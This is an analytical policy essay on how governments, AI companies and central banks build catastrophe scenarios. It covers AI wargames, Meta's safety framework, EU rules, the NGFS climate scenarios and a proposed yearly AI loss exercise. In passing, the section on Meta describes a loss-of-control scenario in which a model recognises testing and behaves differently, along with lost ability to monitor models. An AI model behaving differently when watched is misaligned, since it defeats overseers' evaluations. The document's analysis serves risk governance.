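Carpenter and colleagues cite another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), as an example of what wargames can teach. It found that governments and others "lack a common framework" for analysing and responding to loss of control. These groups disagree about which AI abilities could lead to it and which warning signs matter most, and they have no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

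This finding is important, but crediting it to wargames seems to be a mistake. RAND's summary of the report doesn't mention any exercise, players or sessions as a source for it. The summary does recommend that AI developers hold regular exercises to test how they escalate a problem, but that doesn't mean the finding came from one.

Later exercises in Europe found a similar gap. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. The scenario was about criminal misuse rather than loss of control. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could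 download.

Without an agreed threshold for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had no independent way to assess the model and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. Their government had publicly supported the developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake.

The European sessions make the earlier finding more convincing because they show how a missing threshold can delay a decision. They aren't fully independent confirmation, since Henri van Soest and Sana Zakaria worked on both studies and may have designed a scenario around a gap they already knew about. The officials could still have proved them wrong by pointing to an existing threshold.

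### Finding gaps and estimating risks

A gap in a government's plans is worth investigating even if it comes up in only one session. Only one of the four groups warned about compromised communications, but that warning may be the most useful idea in the Robot Insurgency report. A government can check it without running more exercises, by asking which communication systems would still work and whether the relevant officials know how to use them. It can check in the same way whether it has a list of infrastructure to disconnect, and whether it is clear who may order a company to shut down its robots.

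Biased players and heavy-handed rules matter much less when an exercise is used to find unclear responsibilities. Even an implausible attack can reveal that two departments each think the other is in charge, and a few phone calls can confirm it. But a claim that AI races usually end badly depends on the game being realistic, which is harder to check.

Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a framework for responding to loss of control, and notes that researchers have done a lot of work on preventing it but very little on what to do once it happens. This leaves plenty of room for role-play exercises.

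Governments that prepare responses still have to assess the risks, because they can't prepare for everything. Smith and colleagues list seven main capabilities that players wanted and five sets of plans, all from one of nine scenarios. To choose among them, a government needs at least a rough idea of how likely each disaster is and how much harm the preparation would prevent. Suppose a backup communications network costs $100 million and would save $10 billion in a rogue AI attack. Considering only that benefit, the network is worth buying if the chance of needing it during its lifetime is above 1%. An exercise can help people work out what the network should do, but not whether that chance is 5% or 0.05%.

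The priorities players name may reflect the scenario they have just played. In the virus exercises, participants' highest priority was better monitoring for biological threats. That is sensible, but people who had just spent two hours in an imaginary pandemic were likely to choose it. Tversky and Kahneman's work on availability suggests that the exercise may also make such a pandemic seem more likely to them. Organisers could test this by asking players how probable such a pandemic is before and after each session, and comparing their answers with those of people who didn't play.

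Carpenter and colleagues also point out that existing AI wargames don't produce systematic estimates of losses, which they want insurers to add.

### AI companies rehearse the politics

AI companies also hold exercises, though outsiders know little about them. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported for Axios in October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what might happen after an AI catastrophe. They expect the catastrophe to be a large event, most likely a cyberattack, that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. In these exercises, the executives are concerned with the public and political revolt that would follow.

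The planners assume that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would move quickly to shut AI down. They also expect obstacles, including models that people have already downloaded and an economy that depends heavily on AI investment. They focus mainly on educating members of Congress. According to Curi, executives see no chance of passing regulation now but want to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster.

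An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company holds "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios and said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Many industry insiders told Axios that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. Curi reports this as their opinion, not as a result of the exercises, and gives no probability.

Companies have good reasons to plan for a political crisis, and lawmakers who understand AI would probably write better emergency laws. But a company can rehearse its message to Congress without learning who is allowed to shut down a model outside working hours. The exercises that Somani and colleagues recommend would test decisions like that. OpenAI's exercises may test them too, since the spokesperson's description is broad enough to include them.

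The companies haven't published their scenarios or findings, so governments, insurers and other researchers have learned nothing from the exercises. If one company discovered that it couldn't reach its cloud provider during an attack, its competitors might have the same problem and not know it. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed list of weaknesses would help an attacker. But companies could describe their gaps in general terms, as Smith and colleagues did when they reported that players lacked a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure.

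## Scenarios written by AI developers under company policy and EU rules

AI companies keep their crisis exercises private, but twelve developers have published safety frameworks, policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks from their models. In its framework, a company describes the disasters its models might contribute to and the safeguards it will add if a model becomes capable enough to do so. The same company usually writes the scenarios, designs the tests, judges the results and decides whether to release the model.

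The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that most developers identify their scenarios through threat modelling, a method borrowed from cybersecurity and national security. They start with a broad type of catastrophe and narrow it down to specific outcomes that AI could help an attacker achieve.

### How Meta gets from a disaster to a test

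Meta publishes more of its scenarios than most developers do. The second version of its framework, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dates from April 2026. Meta starts from a disaster and works backwards to a test. For cyberattacks on organisations, the stages are:

1. The outcome is a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, and that AI has made much easier or cheaper.
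2. In the threat scenario, AI contributes substantially to breaking into an organisation with typical security. The attackers get into the network, move between machines and steal data or demand a ransom, at far lower cost or in far less time than they could without advanced AI.
3. The enabling capabilities are what a model would need for this, such as planning a whole intrusion without being noticed or writing malware that common security software misses.
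4. The tests measure those capabilities.

Meta first tests a model on simple hacking puzzles, such as those in Cybench. The model gets ten tries at each puzzle, and if it solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower. Ten tries is generous, since a model with a 13% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent try has about a 75% chance of solving it at least once. Cybench's saturation matters little here, because a model that passes goes on to harder tests. Until it has taken them, Meta treats its risk as high and doesn't deploy it. One of the harder tests uses a simulated company network with ordinary defences. Meta gives one complete break-in within ten tries, without setting off an alarm, as an example of a result that would confirm the high rating.

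These tests would probably catch a model capable of the first three steps of the cloud story, but not the last two. Meta's threat scenarios are closer to threat models than to catastrophic scenarios because they have no dates, named victims or estimated losses. Meta also doesn't put a figure on "significant financial loss", so an underwriter could not price the risks these scenarios describe.

Meta includes an outcome only if it is plausible, catastrophic, impossible at that scale or cost without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta counts an outcome as plausible only if somebody can simulate at least one threat scenario for it. If nobody knows how to test for a disaster, Meta leaves it for further research, however likely it may be. One example is people gradually losing the ability to supervise AI systems because they have relied on them for too long.

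For loss of control, Meta defines outcomes as failures of its own controls, such as losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment or to monitor it in use. In one threat scenario, a model recognises when it is being tested and behaves differently afterwards. Meta doesn't try to list the disasters that might follow such failures, many of which it considers unforeseeable. This approach is sensible because many different disasters could happen only after the same few failures. But each scenario ends before anyone is harmed, so it can't be used to estimate severity.

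### What changed in 2026

Meta published its first framework in February 2025. The table compares its two main risk levels with those of the current version.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model is high risk if | It gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Deploying it could substantially contribute to one |
| Response to high risk | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | Deploy only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
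| A model is critical risk if | A threat scenario would not happen without it, and safeguards can't fix this | Developing it further could substantially contribute to a scenario, or it meets roughly the old test |
| Response to critical risk | Stop development until there are adequate safeguards | Develop only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |

In the first version, Meta (2025) began by checking whether a model had *all* the capabilities that a threat scenario required, reasoning that one missing capability would block the attack. This holds if the attackers depend on the model for everything, but a gang that already knows how to launder money may only need help breaking into networks. Meta could still rate a model that lacked a required capability as high risk after further study, but not as critical.

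A bigger flaw in the old test for critical risk was that it only counted models that were essential to an attack. If two companies each released a model that would let an amateur carry out the same attack, neither model would count as critical, because the amateur could use the other. Under the new main test, a model only has to be "a material factor". Meta also now compares the danger with that in a world without general-purpose AI, so a rival's release no longer makes Meta's own model seem less dangerous.

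The tests have changed less than the definitions. The harder cyber tests now include automating any single step that limits attackers, but Meta's example of a high-risk result is still a complete attack.

Meta lowered the threshold for classifying a model as dangerous, but softened the required response from "stop development" to "develop with mitigations". The practical difference may be small, as Meta would have resumed work under the old rule once it had adequate safeguards. Still, stopping was a clear default that outsiders could check, unlike reducing risk to "acceptable levels". Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), calls the new version more rigorous and does not mention the softer response, though the framework's change log lists it. Meta promises to justify its changes in that log, but the entries mostly describe them without explaining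 the reasons.

The new rules soon became relevant, when Meta introduced its Muse Wonder models in October 2026. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Meta could not rule out that the models were high risk for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards. With safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower. It is unclear whether the old framework would have allowed the release, because one passage ruled out releasing a high-risk model externally, while another required staff to reduce the risk to moderate.

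### Workshops and new scenarios

Meta adds scenarios through workshops with its own experts and, "where relevant", outside ones. For some dangers it expects to need government officials, who may have knowledge that nobody else has. If participants identify a new outcome or threat scenario, Meta designs a test for it. The company holds workshops periodically and when a model seems likely to contribute substantially to a scenario or has new abilities that might bring new risks. The trigger in the first version was much harder to reach because a model had to be able to carry out a scenario from start to finish.

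Meta's framework doesn't name the participants, set a schedule or list the rejected scenarios. The rejected scenarios would be especially useful to outsiders. If Meta turned down an expert's proposed scenario of an attack on a cloud provider, readers would want to know whether the attack was implausible or just hard to test.

Meta also promises to review the whole framework at least once a year. The second version came 14 months after the first.

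### Scores for twelve developers

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, using practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power as the standard. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. One researcher scored the first three areas and another the fourth, and two more checked the results for consistency. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if the company had written nothing about it and 100% if the company had addressed it in an exemplary way.

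Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall from 100% comes from companies not doing what a competitor already does.

Meta scored highest on risk modelling, with 41%, followed by xAI with 31%. The others scored between 4% and 29%. Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. Stelling and colleagues considered xAI's five steps towards a chemical or biological weapon the best example in any framework. None of the twelve companies published the probability or severity of its scenarios. All scored 10% or less on open-ended testing for unfamiliar kinds of risk, and on using the results to improve their risk models.

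There are reasons to be careful with these scores. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which builds quantitative risk models and thinks companies should have them. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall. The study covered only written commitments, so a company could score well by describing a bad process thoroughly, or badly by keeping a good one private. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, using a broader set of measures, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

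The scores are also out of date for some companies. The study scored Meta's first framework, for example, and Meta has since published a second. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) later credited Meta with publishing more detail on threat modelling. The study's finding about missing probabilities still applies to Meta, because the second framework doesn't include any.

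### What the EU's Code of Practice adds

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Developers can show they comply by signing the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, and giving the AI Office a framework that meets the Code's requirements.

Signatories must identify each model's systemic risks, which must always include four: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must then write scenarios for each risk, use them to build risk models with state-of-the-art methods, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. That goes further than any of the twelve frameworks, although the estimate can be in words. The number of scenarios and their level of detail only have to be appropriate, which gives the company a lot of discretion.

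The organisation METR has drafted a framework, based mainly on the Code, for an imaginary developer. Under an August version (METR, 2025), the developer would reassess its framework at least once a year, or sooner after a material change. It would also obtain independent assessments of its models, report serious incidents by set deadlines and publish summaries where necessary. A later draft, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (METR, 2025), marks which parts came from which measure of the Code.

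Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025, though the Act still applies to the company. Meta's second framework nevertheless has a review rule very similar to the Code's. It requires Meta to update the framework every twelve months, or earlier if Meta has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework is no longer adequate or that the company isn't following it.

The duties for these models began in August 2025, but under the Act's timetable the European Commission could not fine a developer for breaking them until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On that timetable, the Commission had held the power to fine for only four months by December 2026, which is little time to establish what counts as an appropriate scenario.

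Under the Code, companies write the scenarios and the government reads them, which is the reverse of the Treasury's exercise. The AI Office can object to a scenario that is too vague, but it will find a missing scenario harder to notice.

### When the company sets its own test

Letting developers write scenarios has strong practical advantages. They can study a model months before outsiders see it, and can test a version without safeguards. If staff find an unexpected ability, they can draft a new threat scenario the same week, long before a government could convene a panel.

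A developer that writes its own scenarios loses money if one of them delays a release. xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds. Its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final framework, published in August, no longer had them. xAI may have removed them for other reasons, but an outside author would not have had this financial reason to do so.

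Meta's first framework contained a subtler version of the problem. If a model reached critical risk, Meta would pause and look for other barriers to the catastrophe. If it found one, it would add a new threat scenario and could lower the model's rating from critical to high. Finding real barriers is good risk assessment, but the people searching would work for a company with an expensive model on hold, and each new scenario they wrote could help end the pause.

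Under Meta's second framework, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under the Chief AI Officer, assign the risk level. Either can approve deployment after the safeguards are in place. An internal governance team and a board oversee the process, but neither has to approve individual ratings.

A company also decides how good its safeguards must be. For example, Meta would require safe answers to at least 80% of the questions in a biological weapons test, and to at least 40% when testers use typical methods of getting around safeguards. Meta may set a higher standard for more dangerous models and requires other evidence too, but an independent author might well have chosen higher starting figures.

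Competition can weaken the standards further. The versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies that Stelling and colleagues examined allowed each company to consider rivals' practices when judging its own safeguards. If every company does this, one careless developer can lower the standard for all of them.

California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. These fines should encourage companies to keep their promises, but also to make them vague, because a company that promises a test "as appropriate" is much harder to fine than one that promises it every three months.

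### Secrecy, and who else could write the scenarios

Meta withholds the detailed steps of its threat scenarios and the full list of abilities each would require, because it is still working out how to balance transparency with security. The security concern is reasonable, since a complete pathway to a biological weapon, with the hardest steps marked, would help someone trying to build one. Meta also redacts trade secrets from its reports on individual models, and says it will explain redactions as far as it safely can.

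Danger to the public is a reason to keep a weapons scenario from almost everyone, but commercial sensitivity does not justify withholding it from a regulator bound by confidentiality. xAI has published five steps, which suggests that companies can outline a pathway without giving instructions.

When Muse Wonder came out, Meta published its ratings in a model card and said a full report with more safety evaluations would be available soon. Outsiders therefore saw the ratings before the full evidence for them. They also cannot count on independent testers to fill the gap, since none of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

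Carpenter and his co-authors propose that a separate agency write the scenarios, partly so that the estimators have no stake in them. Shared scenarios would also make companies' ratings comparable. At present, one developer may rate its model as moderate and another rate a similar model as high only because they wrote different scenarios. If both assessed the same attack on the same imaginary hospital network, a regulator could see whether different ratings came from the models or only from the companies' standards.

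An outside body could write a few AI scenarios a year and have developers supply the private information. The Treasury already works this way with insurers. It describes the attack without knowing what each insurer has covered in Ashburn, and the insurers supply that information. Developers could fairly object that an outside author knows too little about unreleased models, so they would keep writing their own scenarios for dangers that only they can see. Developers could also train a model to do well on a shared test, and a single set of scenarios would give the whole industry the same blind spots.

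## Climate scenarios for central banks: many authors and regular revision

If an outside body wrote AI scenarios for every developer, somebody would have to pay for them, correct them and keep them current for years. Central banks have had shared climate scenarios since 2020 through the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a voluntary group of central banks and financial supervisors. The scenarios continued after the US Federal Reserve left the group. A mistake in their most important loss estimate, which came from a paper that *Nature* retracted in December 2025, has caused more trouble.

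Eight members founded the network in December 2017. By January 2026 it had 152 members and 24 observers, according to its current strategy, *From Principles to Practice* (NGFS, 2026). The French central bank provides the network's secretariat.

### Who does what

Central bankers in the network set the questions. For example, what would happen to the economy if the world cut its net carbon emissions to zero by 2050, if it started late, or if governments kept their current policies? Research institutes then do the modelling, and banks and their supervisors use the results:

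1. Three teams each run an "integrated assessment model", which simulates energy, land use and climate together. IIASA's *Network for Greening the Financial System* names the models as GCAM from the University of Maryland, REMIND-MAgPIE from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), and MESSAGE-GLOBIOM from IIASA itself, a research institute in Austria.
2. A damage function, which is a formula fitted to past data, converts changes in the climate into lost economic output.
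3. The National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR) in London feeds the results into NiGEM, its model of the world economy. NIESR's *NGFS Scenarios Phase III* explains that it builds a separate baseline for each of the three models so that the starting points match.
4. Supervisors and banks use the output to work out which loans and investments would lose value.

The work is divided a little less neatly than this list suggests. Staff from the Bank of England, the Banque de France and the Bank of Finland helped lead work on the website that presents the scenarios, as NGFS acknowledges there. Anyone can download the economic and energy data from IIASA and the data on physical impacts from Climate Analytics, another research institute.

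Two American charities, Bloomberg Philanthropies and the ClimateWorks Foundation, paid for the modelling behind the first five releases. PIK's *NGFS VI* lists only ClimateWorks as the funder of its 2026 project, which runs from 1 January to 31 December. PIK expects to make further improvements in 2027, but a one-year grant is insecure funding for scenarios that central banks all over the world use.

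Nobody involved estimates how likely the scenarios are. *New NGFS short-term scenarios for central banks supervisors*, from the financial think tank Carbon Tracker, notes that the network deliberately leaves out probabilities and suggests that users hire experts or infer expectations from markets. The long-term scenarios focus more on gradual change over decades than on sudden disasters. They leave out tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, which are probably the closest thing in climate science to a catastrophic scenario.

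### Five releases and a slower schedule

| Release | Date | What it added or changed |
|---|---|---|
| First | June 2020 | A first shared set of scenarios |
| Second | June 2021 | Results for individual countries |
| Third | 2022 | Direct links between the climate models and an expanded NiGEM |
| Fourth | 2023 | Estimates of losses from extreme weather, which the fifth release reused |
| Fifth | November 2024 | A new damage function, and national climate commitments up to March 2024 |
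| Short-term set | May 2025 | Scenarios for the next five years |
| Sixth | Due at the end of 2026 | Another new method for estimating damage |

The first five NGFS releases came out about 13 months apart on average. The network has since moved to a two-year cycle, and it spent 2025 writing explanatory notes and making the data easier to use. It had not listed the sixth release among its publications by late October 2026.

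Early versions were rough. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England, who chaired the network's work on scenarios in 2020, called the first release "only our first step", in remarks published by Markets Media. Researchers who later compared the releases had to leave out the first because its stories were inconsistent and its variables were later redefined. Their study, summarised in Altiorem's *How certain can we be about NGFS Climate Scenarios?*, examined 254 variables and found that the models differ substantially even in their reported starting values.

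### A wrong exchange rate in Uzbekistan

In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of PIK published a paper in *Nature* on how climate change would affect incomes. They compared economic growth in about 1,600 regions over four decades with the regions' temperature and rainfall. Less than seven months later, the network used their results as the damage function in its fifth release.

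There were good reasons to switch. The old function counted only changes in average temperature, while the new one also covered temperature swings, total rainfall, wet days and extreme downpours. It also allowed a bad year to affect growth for up to ten years afterwards, and NGFS (2024) attributes most of the increase in losses to this lasting effect. Suppose a heatwave lowers growth by 0.2 percentage points. If growth recovers the next year, the economy ends up about 0.2% smaller than it would have been, but if growth stays that much lower for ten years, the economy ends up about 2% smaller.

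Estimated losses in 2050 rose from 2–5% of world output to 7–15%, depending on the scenario. These losses are relative to output in a world without climate change, not to today's output. An economy of $100 trillion that grows by 2% a year reaches $164 trillion after 25 years, and a 15% loss would leave it at $139 trillion. The change of method alone would have raised the estimates by even more, but the network also dropped the more pessimistic assumptions it had used in earlier releases to compensate for a damage function that probably underestimated losses.

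PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the error to the data for Uzbekistan's economy. The study's figures for 1995 to 1999 came from UN reports and were wrongly converted into local currency at the market exchange rate, instead of a rate based on what money buys in each country. Figures from 2000 onwards came from Uzbekistan's statistics agency. The two sets didn't match, so output seemed to jump between 1999 and 2000.

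An error like this can have a large effect. Suppose a region's output rises from 100 to 104, but a conversion error halves the first figure. The data then show growth of 108% instead of 4%. A statistical model fitted to these data will attribute part of that jump to the weather, and a few entries this extreme can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones.

Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang pointed out the anomaly in *Nature* on 6 August 2025. When they removed Uzbekistan, the projected loss in 2100 fell from 62% to 23%, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the blog The Patriot Factor (2025) reposted. A week later Christof Schötz, who is himself partly based at PIK, published a second criticism. The economies of neighbouring regions tend to grow and shrink together, so 20 such regions provide less evidence than 20 unrelated ones. The paper had not adequately allowed for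 this, and Schötz argued that its results were no longer statistically significant after a proper correction.

Kotz and his co-authors accepted most of this and revised the analysis. Their central estimate of the mid-century loss fell only slightly, from 18.8% to 17.4%, but the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. *Nature* decided that the changes were too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision still did not account for strong correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone.

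The drop from 62% to 23% can't be compared directly with the much smaller drop from 18.8% to 17.4%, because the figures refer to different years and the authors did more than fix the Uzbek data. They also discarded growth figures that spanned two data sources and added a term to control for trends unrelated to climate. They say that with these changes, removing Uzbekistan no longer makes much difference. The new version had not passed peer review when the authors retracted the old one.

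The choice between these corrections matters a great deal to a bank. If the network's 15% loss shrank in the same proportion as the authors' central estimate, it would be about 14%. If it shrank as much as the critics' figure for 2100, it would be about 5.6%, close to the 5% in the previous release. This scaling is crude because the second ratio comes from a different year, but it shows that the error could account for anything from a small part of the increase from 5% to 15% to nearly all of it.

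### Who had used the numbers

Commercial suppliers had adopted the new estimate. Ortec Finance, whose software helps financial institutions analyse climate scenarios, updated its data to the fifth release and told customers that projected physical damage by mid-century had risen two- to fourfold.

Supervisors had mostly been slower. *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios*, published by the consultancy Forvis Mazars after the fifth release, listed regulators that had used NGFS scenarios to test banks and insurers. The Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Canada had used the second release, Singapore's central bank the third, and those of Hong Kong and Japan the fourth. None of these exercises used the faulty estimate. Other regulators may have used it later, but *A huge retraction, the usual playbook and reason for optimism*, from the American think tank AEI, seems to exaggerate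 in claiming that the paper had a potential financial impact on "just about everyone".

### How the network responded

In August 2025 the network told users in a notice that the authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results". This was the authors' view, and the network did not mention that the critics had found a far larger effect.

On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) published a fuller statement. It summarised both criticisms, listed which results depended on the paper, and announced an independent scientific advisory committee for future releases. The list showed that banks that had used only the costs of moving away from fossil fuels could mostly carry on as before, as could anyone using the short-term scenarios. The network could produce the list quickly because its data already labelled the effects of physical damage separately from other effects.

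But the statement did not say which damage estimate to use in the meantime. It asked users to be "aware" of the retraction and promised a new method at the end of 2026, more than a year after the first criticism appeared. The AEI article argues that the network should have corrected the damage function immediately.

A hasty replacement could also have been wrong, and changing the figures in the middle of a bank's exercise causes problems. The network could instead have published the results from the old and new damage functions as a range until reviewers had examined the revised paper. Its overview of the fifth release already included a chart of global losses under both functions.

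The network would have done better to show a range of estimates from the start. Pielke's *Too Big to Fail* quotes critics who asked why it had relied on a single paper when another study had tried 800 plausible damage functions and found anything from large benefits to large losses. Other critics think even the retracted estimate was too low. Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk* summarises a report that recommends testing several functions and showing a range, such as losses of 44% to 88% of output at 3°C of warming. The fifth release put the loss at that temperature at 30%, according to Carbon Tracker's *NGFS scenarios and the damage done*.

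Independence was also a problem. PIK leads the modelling, and the network lists Kotz and Wenz as dataset authors. Wenz had also co-written the study behind the previous damage function. Some of the people supplying the scenarios had therefore written the research that the network needed to judge. This doesn't suggest misconduct, since few people do this work. The new committee should help if its members are willing to reject the modellers' work.

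### The Federal Reserve leaves

The US Federal Reserve joined the network in December 2020, shortly after Joe Biden's election. It withdrew on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump's inauguration. Five of its seven governors voted to leave and the other two abstained (Associated Press, *Federal Reserve says it will leave climate change organization*). The Federal Reserve (2025) said that the network's work had broadened to issues "outside of the Board's statutory mandate". Republicans in Congress had criticised its membership for some time. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits, announced its withdrawal four days later.

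The network kept growing after the Federal Reserve left. It had 144 members in December 2024, before the withdrawal, and 152 just over a year later. It published its first short-term scenarios in May 2025, less than four months after the withdrawal. The Treasury's terrorism exercise is run by one government and could not continue without it.

However, this was a fairly mild test, because the charities paid for the modelling and the Federal Reserve was mainly an important user of the scenarios and didn't run any of the models. GCAM, one of the three integrated assessment models, would be harder to replace. Some of the Maryland researchers who supply the network's data work at an institute that the university shares with the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which belongs to the US government. If the government stopped the laboratory from taking part, the network might lose GCAM.

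### What would work for AI

An AI programme could copy the way the network labels its data. If it recorded the benchmark, expert panel or paper behind every loss estimate, its maintainers could find the affected results as soon as one of those sources proved unreliable. They should also keep at least two estimates of each important quantity and decide in advance which one users should fall back on.

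Support from many countries would help too, but it may be harder to get. Central banks can share climate data freely because a rainfall projection is no use to an attacker. A detailed scenario for an AI-aided attack on a power grid could help one, so an AI network with 150 members would probably have to keep some of its best work from most members.

The network's schedule would be too slow for AI. The power stations and buildings in an energy model last for decades, so two-year-old data on them are usually still useful. AI capabilities change much faster, and SaferAI's cyberattack models lost one of their two benchmarks within seven months. The fifth climate release came eight months after its cut-off date for national commitments, and even that gap would be too long for an assumption about what AI can do. Other parts of an AI scenario, such as how many hospitals depend on one cloud provider,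 change more slowly, so revising them yearly would probably be enough.

The network also takes a long time to develop scenarios for new subjects. It is now starting to study the loss of species and ecosystems, and its secretary general, Yann Marin, expects fully developed scenarios to take a few more years (De Meulemeester, 2026, *NGFS widens nature risk research as central banks grapple with biodiversity threats*).

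The biggest difference is in the evidence. Climate modellers share well-tested physics and decades of measurements, and critics found the Uzbek error by removing one country and rerunning the calculation. An AI programme could also remove one expert or assumption and see how much the total changes. But if removing an expert cut the total by two-thirds, there would be no records of past AI catastrophes to help decide whether that expert had been wrong.

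## Proposals for a standing AI catastrophe exercise

In August 2026, Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors proposed that the US government run a yearly AI exercise similar to the Treasury's exercise for terrorism. Officials would describe an AI catastrophe, and insurers would estimate what it would cost. Two other 2026 papers cover parts of this work, such as how to share risk models and when to revise them. The hardest questions are who would pay for the exercise each year and whether insurers can estimate AI losses while many of them are trying to stop covering AI altogether.

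### The August 2026 proposal

The idea of a permanent federal body for AI emergencies is a little older. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended a government unit to forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers in a crisis. It also recommended that the government write a response plan for each of several scenarios, decide in advance what would trigger each plan, and hold regular drills to find the plans' faults. None of its ten recommendations called for estimating losses.

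Carpenter and colleagues add the insurers in their essay. They want the AI exercise to work much like the Treasury's, but that still leaves many choices open.

| Job | In the Treasury's exercise | To decide for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | A Treasury office describes one attack a year | Which office has the expertise |
| Estimating | Insurers calculate their losses | Whether anyone also estimates the frequency |
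| Collecting | An outside company adds up the answers | Whether AI developers must supply data too |
| Publishing | The scenario is public, and the totals go to Congress | How much detail is safe |
| Acting | Nobody has to do anything | Who must respond, and by when |

A list of losses without frequencies can't show which disaster deserves attention first. *Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter and colleagues, calls for underwriters to estimate both but describes only loss estimates.

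The last row concerns the hope expressed in the essay that regulators would use the scenarios to find the most dangerous weaknesses. Wasil and colleagues' response plans would make this more likely. If the exercise found that hospitals would lose their records for nine days, for example, the health department could have six months to write a plan and would then have to test it in a drill.

The Treasury could try out much of this without a new programme. Its 2026 attack scenario already included malware at a cloud provider, and the terrorists in the next one could use an AI model to write the malware. A purely criminal attack or an accident would probably need a new law, because the existing law is about terrorism insurance. A trial would be cheap, and *Dark Speculation* says that the best way to find out whether its method is useless is to try it.

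Some tools that could be useful for AI exist too. According to the essay, the risk analytics firm Moody's is developing a commercial product that assigns losses to the Treasury's reporting categories. The Treasury has also joined the National Science Foundation in setting up a research centre to help insurers model risk.

### Who should write the scenarios?

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and his co-authors say that a public authority, a non-profit or an investment firm might set up an institute to write scenarios. They name RAND, the research organisation MITRE and the Georgetown Wargaming Society as models, and expect its costs to fall as its staff gain experience.

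A government agency can order insurers to answer and can read classified intelligence, but a president who wants faster AI development could press it to write mild scenarios. A non-profit is further from politics but can't compel anyone to answer. An insurer or investment firm has its own money at stake, which should make it careful, but it also has good reasons to keep its best scenarios private and to ignore disasters that wouldn't cost it money.

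A reasonable compromise would be for a non-profit institute to write the scenarios and an agency to send them to insurers. The agency would have to give written reasons for rejecting a scenario, since otherwise it could reject every one that embarrassed the government.

The exercise could also use several teams of writers. Carpenter and his co-authors note that a team that keeps working on one kind of disaster may get faster but lose the benefit of fresh approaches. In the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, participants nearly agreed that the field needs many risk models instead of one. If models with different assumptions give similar results, people can trust those results more. If the results differ, comparing the models shows which assumptions matter most. Weather forecasters average their models, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Nobody can do that for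 AI catastrophes, because no model has a record of predicting them.

Competing teams could also help estimate how many disasters nobody has imagined, which one team can't do alone. Jackson and colleagues list measuring coverage as a research priority. One rough method comes from biologists, who estimate fish populations by marking and releasing one catch, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second. Suppose two teams independently write 20 scenarios each, and 10 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's scenarios, which suggests that it has found about half of all there are. The total would then be about 40, of which the two teams have found 30. If only two scenarios were on both lists, the total would be about 200.

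Estimating the total number of possible disasters from the overlap between teams' lists assumes that every disaster is equally easy to think of, which is false. Teams that read the same news will overlap more than the method assumes, so it will usually underestimate the total. But even a low estimate of how many disasters are missing could stop an agency from thinking its list is complete.

Somebody would have to combine the teams' work. Workshop participants liked the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses models that many groups have built independently. But they also noted that it works by consensus, so governments that prefer low estimates can put pressure on it. AI developers would have the same motive. Publishing every team's estimate beside the combined one would make this pressure easier to spot.

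### Common parts and missing owners

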